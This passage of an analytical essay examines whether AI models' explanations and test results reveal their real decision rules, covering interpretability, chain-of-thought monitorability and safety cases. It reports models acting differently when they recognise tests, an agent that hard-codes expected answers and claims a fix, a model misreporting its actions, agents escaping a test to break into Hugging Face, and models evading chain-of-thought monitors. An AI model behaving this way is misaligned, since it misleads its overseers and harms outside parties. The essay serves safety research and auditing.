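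This calculation also assumes that the test cases come from the same mix as the real ones, which is often false. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests. Longer tasks gave the model more opportunities to do something unwanted, so running more short tests might not have helped.

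The mismatch is worst if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends tracking whether models recognise tests, and halting when they do too often. If a model followed one rule in tests it recognised and another in real use, no number of those tests would reveal the second rule. The first premise therefore holds more because tests differ from real use than because there are too few of them.

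### From a possible rule to a likely one

The second premise is logically true, since infinitely many rules fit any finite list of answers. But tests of bridges and medicines have the same limit, and people rely on both anyway. Showing that the premise is a practical concern requires evidence that training does produce rules that fail outside the tests.

Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A rule based only on objects gives the same answers as one based on objects or words when pictures contain no writing, so ordinary tests would not have predicted the mistake. A system with this weakness would be dangerous if an airport used it to look for weapons.

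Kästner and Crook use the case to argue for studying the inside of a network. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Someone could have found the same weakness by putting a handwritten label on an apple, but they would have needed a reason to try. The best argument for looking inside is that it can suggest tests nobody would otherwise think of.

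The shortcuts researchers have found in language models also support the premise, especially those that appeared in ordinary models without anyone planting them. These findings show that passing a test is weak evidence that a model follows the intended rule when it could also pass with an easier one, but not how often a given model follows a bad rule.

### When the explanation and the tests miss the same thing

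The third premise is only that a stated rule *may* be wrong, which earlier experiments establish. The loan model never cited nationality, and the twelve open models Young tested left out the hint in about 30% of cases.

Some wrong explanations are more useful than others. Barez and colleagues sort unfaithful reasoning by what a reader can still learn from it. When a hint decides the answer and the model writes an unrelated justification, the reasoning is actively misleading. Sometimes a model makes a mistake in one step and later corrects it without saying so. For example, it calculates that the long side of a triangle is 16 cm, then uses the right value of 13 cm. The final answer is correct, but the written steps don't lead to it. In a third group, the model uses a memorised pattern that its reasoning leaves out, and they call this reasoning incomplete rather than false. They put Haiku's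 account of 36+59 in this group, which seems generous, since the carried 1 looks like a false step and not just an omission.

Good test results and a good explanation aren't enough even together, because they can easily fail in the same cases. The people who write tests have expectations about how a task works, and a model that guesses at its own method draws on text by people with the same expectations. If nobody thinks of the doctor's suspicion as a possible rule, the tests won't vary it and the model's explanation won't include it.

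Barez and colleagues give three reasons to treat a model's explanations differently from a person's, even if a bank's human loan officers also take few tests and give unreliable reasons. In critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and licences, whereas people often accept a chain of thought without any such check. Training can teach a model to separate what it thinks from what it says, and people are not normally trained to do this. Researchers are also allowed to inspect a network in ways they may not inspect a person. The first reason is the most useful in practice, because it implies that a bank should audit its model's decisions at least as closely as it audits its staff.

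### Which wrong explanations do harm

Haiku's account of carrying the 1 does little harm, because someone who believes it will still expect the right sum and can check that sum on paper.

By contrast, someone who believes the loan model's claim that the size of the deficit decided the case will wrongly expect a Canadian and an American with the same finances to get the same answer. A rejected American might spend a year reducing his deficit, apply again, and be rejected again. Kästner and Crook mention research on *recourse*, meaning what people would have to change to get a different decision. A false explanation gives them the wrong advice. The reason for a rejection also matters in itself, because rejecting someone for his nationality is unfair even if he could never have repaid the loan.

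In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, notes that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, so opaque models can't be used to make them. A model that writes fluent reasons could appear to meet this requirement while leaving the applicant no better informed about the decision.

A false account of why a model passed a test can be harmful. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a program, and the agent writes the tests' expected answers into the code. If the agent reports that it fixed the bug, the programmer will run the program on other inputs and get wrong results.

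A wrong description of a model's rule is dangerous when people act on it in cases where the described rule and the real one give different results. For example, if Haiku's estimates were poor for some rare kind of number, and a hospital used it to add up drug doses without checking the totals, Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 would give staff false confidence in those totals.

A wrong description can also lead engineers to fix the wrong part of a system. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign, and its written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe this reasoning will try to improve the car's detection, when the fault is in the classification.

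### Models that cannot report and models that will not

Suppose the loan model writes that it rejected an American because of his deficit. The model may be unable to report its rule, because information about the effect of nationality never reaches the parts of the network that produce explanations. Or it may be able to report the rule but give the deficit instead, because training has favoured explanations that sound respectable. In both cases it writes what people usually write about rejected loans, so a reader can't tell from the sentence which case it is.

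"Will not" here means that the network could produce the true report, but training has made a false one more likely. This need not involve an intention to deceive.

The remedy depends on whether a model cannot report its rule or will not. If it cannot, developers might connect its explanations to the rule by training it on explanations they have checked by experiment. If that does not work, they need a tool that reads the rule directly from the network. If the model will not report its rule, developers need to find out what rewarded the false explanation and stop rewarding it.

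The wrong remedy can make things worse. If developers reward admissions in a model that has no information about its rule, it may learn to confess to shortcuts it does not use. If they penalise suspicious reasoning in a model that could report its rule, they may only teach it to write more innocent-looking reasoning, as Baker and colleagues found. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express.

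OpenAI accidentally broke this rule in some of its own training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined the company's evidence that the mistake had not made the reasoning less useful, and mostly agreed with its analysis. So grading a chain of thought does not always have the effect that Baker and colleagues saw.

The two kinds of failure are easier to distinguish when the information missing from a model's account is in the text it reads. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. The text an agent reads normally includes a record of its actions, so lack of access is a less likely explanation here than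 for a hidden step in adding two numbers. The agent could still have overlooked something in a long record.

To test whether a model knows a hidden rule, researchers have to change what the model is inclined to report and see whether it then describes the rule correctly. The introspection adapters came close to such a test, because they drew correct descriptions from many models trained not to confess. This suggests that the models already had the information. But an adapter changes the network, so it may have created a connection that did not exist before.

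If a model may be deceptive, asking it directly is a poor test. Amodei compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists. He thinks their answers can reveal something, but not enough to rely on.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

A 2026 incident shows why an investigator might need to know the aim behind an action. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security escaped their test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After investigating the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, METR reported in August that they seemed to have attacked primarily to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

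The agents' "motive" here means the aim that best predicts what they would have done in different circumstances. If their aim was to get the answers, they should have stopped once they had them, and they should have had no reason to break out of a test with no stored answers. If their aim was to get information about the scorer, they might attack any system that seemed likely to contain it, even when there were no answers to steal.

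The break-in alone is consistent with either aim, as would be an agent's later statement that it had only been trying to complete its task. To decide between the two aims, an investigator has to compare what the agents wrote at the time with what they looked for, what they ignored and when they stopped. Even then, the investigator can only judge which aim is most likely, so METR was right to write "seemed".

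Some precautions don't depend on knowing which rule a model runs on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolated test environments alone, and that the responsible course is to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Cutting the connection helps whatever the agents were after, but developers need to know what that aim was to change the training so that the next model doesn't develop it.

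### How much of the mechanism must anyone know?

Amodei argues that developers need to see far more of what happens inside their models. He hopes for something like a medical scan that would detect a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with its other weaknesses. In an early trial, one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of tools that read the network's internals. Others could succeed without these tools, so the trial shows that the tools are useful but not that they are necessary.

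Kästner and Crook also want an account of how the whole system works, but they take their approach from biology. Researchers would divide the system into functions, find the part that carries out each one, and test their account by experiment. Kästner and Crook object that most existing methods explain one decision at a time. Such a method can show, for example, that the label on the apple influenced CLIP, but not why CLIP relied on the label or what it will do with other objects.

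Their argument that we need general knowledge of a model is convincing, but we can have that knowledge without knowing the model's mechanism, as with the hospital model that repeats the doctor's suspicion. Knowing the mechanism matters when nobody has guessed the rule, or when the rule might change in conditions that nobody can test.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues against seeking mechanistic explanations of language models. It compares the models to other complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use has to fit into about a paragraph. Any summary that short will leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

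The essay also notes that one team needed months to find the neurons behind a single task in a model with 70 billion parameters, and that those neurons did less well when the task's format changed slightly. It adds that Google DeepMind gave less priority to one leading method after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. The essay recommends *representation engineering*, a method its writers work on themselves, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons.

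The point about compression is right about complete explanations, but we may not need one to deal with a safety problem. "It approves Canadians and rejects Americans" is a short sentence about a model with billions of parameters, and a bank that learned this would stop using the model. The comparison with weather also has a weakness. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have reliable laws about pressure and temperature, and nobody has comparable laws for language models.

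Research since May 2025 has also narrowed the disagreement. The J-space and the natural language autoencoders both read patterns spread across many neurons, as representation engineering does, and researchers tested both by changing a network's internal states. The results are better than the essay's verdict of almost no returns would suggest. But no method has yet recovered a complete multi-step procedure, so the essay's doubts about full mechanistic understanding still stand.

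### Relying on written reasoning while it lasts

Korbak and colleagues propose a third approach, which is to monitor models through their chains of thought for as long as these remain informative. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this method valuable but "fragile".

A developer can reject chains of thought as explanations and still have good reason to monitor them. An explanation of a loan decision has to include the factor that decided it, but someone monitoring an agent needs only some sign that it is about to do something harmful. Barez and colleagues accept that unfaithful reasoning can still provide such a sign. How well this works is called *monitorability*, which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

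OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' lack of control over their reasoning as a safety advantage, because it makes it harder for them to keep things out of their chains of thought. Later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI concluded that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

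OpenAI says the evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's programming work, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

A fall in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour when monitorability has fallen too, because the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor flagged 80 of them. If Astra received 40 flags, it may have misbehaved in 50 tasks and been caught at the same rate, or in 100 tasks and been caught at half the rate. The second possibility is less likely, though still possible, if the monitor can also see the model's actions, which are harder to misrepresent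 than its reasons.

Astra's design may also matter for later models. It uses a *looped transformer*, which passes activations through the same layers more than once. Korbak and colleagues based their hopes partly on the limit to how many steps a network can take before it has to write something down, and looping raises that limit. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed because they feared other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though Astra itself did not necessarily alarm them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

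*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal of 30 November that developers should meet agreed conditions before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model's reasoning is honest, so the other evaluations would have to.

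### Safety cases with more than one layer

OpenAI concluded from Astra that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Later that month it published guidelines for *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people.

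Under the guidelines, developers should train the model not to misbehave, contain it so that misbehaviour does little damage, and monitor it so that someone can intervene. The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

OpenAI already uses one source of evidence that doesn't depend on the model's words. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity for every token it produces. When they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Such a classifier can recognise that a state often comes before misbehaviour without explaining what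 the network is computing. In this respect it is closer to what AI Frontiers recommends than to Amodei's scan.

Several layers are much better than one only if they fail in different cases. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their failures are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous action in a thousand. But if all three share half of their misses, 5% of dangerous actions will get past all of them. Layers could share misses if developers trained a classifier on cases they had labelled by reading chains of thought, because the classifier might learn to overlook whatever the reasoning leaves out.

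*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, which describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against misaligned behaviour once it is widely used, and monitoring as an additional layer. But whether a model is aligned depends on which rule it follows, and developers have to judge this from tests, monitoring and what they can see inside the network. A safety case that relies on alignment therefore depends on the quality of that evidence.

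### What an auditor may infer

An auditor might examine a bank's loan model that, by its own account, bases its decisions on income and expenses. The auditor would want to know whether it also uses nationality.

From the explanation alone, the auditor can infer very little. How much it should count depends on how often a model with the bad rule would say the same thing. If $e$ is the explanation, then

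$$\frac{P(\text{bad rule}\mid e)}{P(\text{good rule}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{bad rule})}{P(\text{good rule})}\times\frac{P(e\mid\text{bad rule})}{P(e\mid\text{good rule})}.$$

Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model uses the bad rule. A model with the good rule would cite only finances 95% of the time, and a model with the bad rule would do so 90% of the time. An explanation that cites only finances then lowers the probability of the bad rule only to 9.5%. If models with the bad rule reported it 70% of the time, and so cited only finances 30% of the time, the probability would fall to 3.4%. The auditor seldom knows these rates for the model in question, so it is better to treat the explanation as a suggestion about what to test. An explanation that the model favours Canadians would be more informative, because a model that was only guessing would be unlikely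 to produce it, but it would still need checking.

The auditor can learn much more by testing what the explanation predicts. If the model goes only by finances, changing an applicant's nationality should not change the decision. If changing nationality makes no difference in 300 randomly chosen applications, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would matter in fewer than about 1% of similar ones. The auditor should also change the finances, since a model that approved everyone would pass the first test. These tests work whether the explanation came from privileged access or a good guess.

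But the result covers only the changes the auditor made and the kinds of applicant in the sample. The model may ignore the nationality box and use the applicant's place of birth instead. It may also respond differently to an application that looks artificial.

Intervening inside the network can support a claim about how the model reaches its decision. Suppose researchers find an internal state that represents the applicant's deficit. If they change that state but not the application, and the decision changes as the explanation predicts, the auditor may infer that the model uses the state in cases like these. That gives some reason to expect similar decisions on untested applications that produce the same state.

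The auditor should be more careful when altering a state has no effect, because another part of the network may have taken over that state's role. Nationality, for example, may still affect the decision. Barez and colleagues also warn that an intervention can change more than the researchers intended, and that the most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models.

With all three kinds of evidence, the auditor could tell the bank that the model's decisions on applications like those tested depend on the deficit, and that changing the stated nationality almost never alters them. The auditor could not rule out every way nationality might influence a decision. If the bank began lending in another country, where applicants and their paperwork differ, the auditor would have to repeat the tests.
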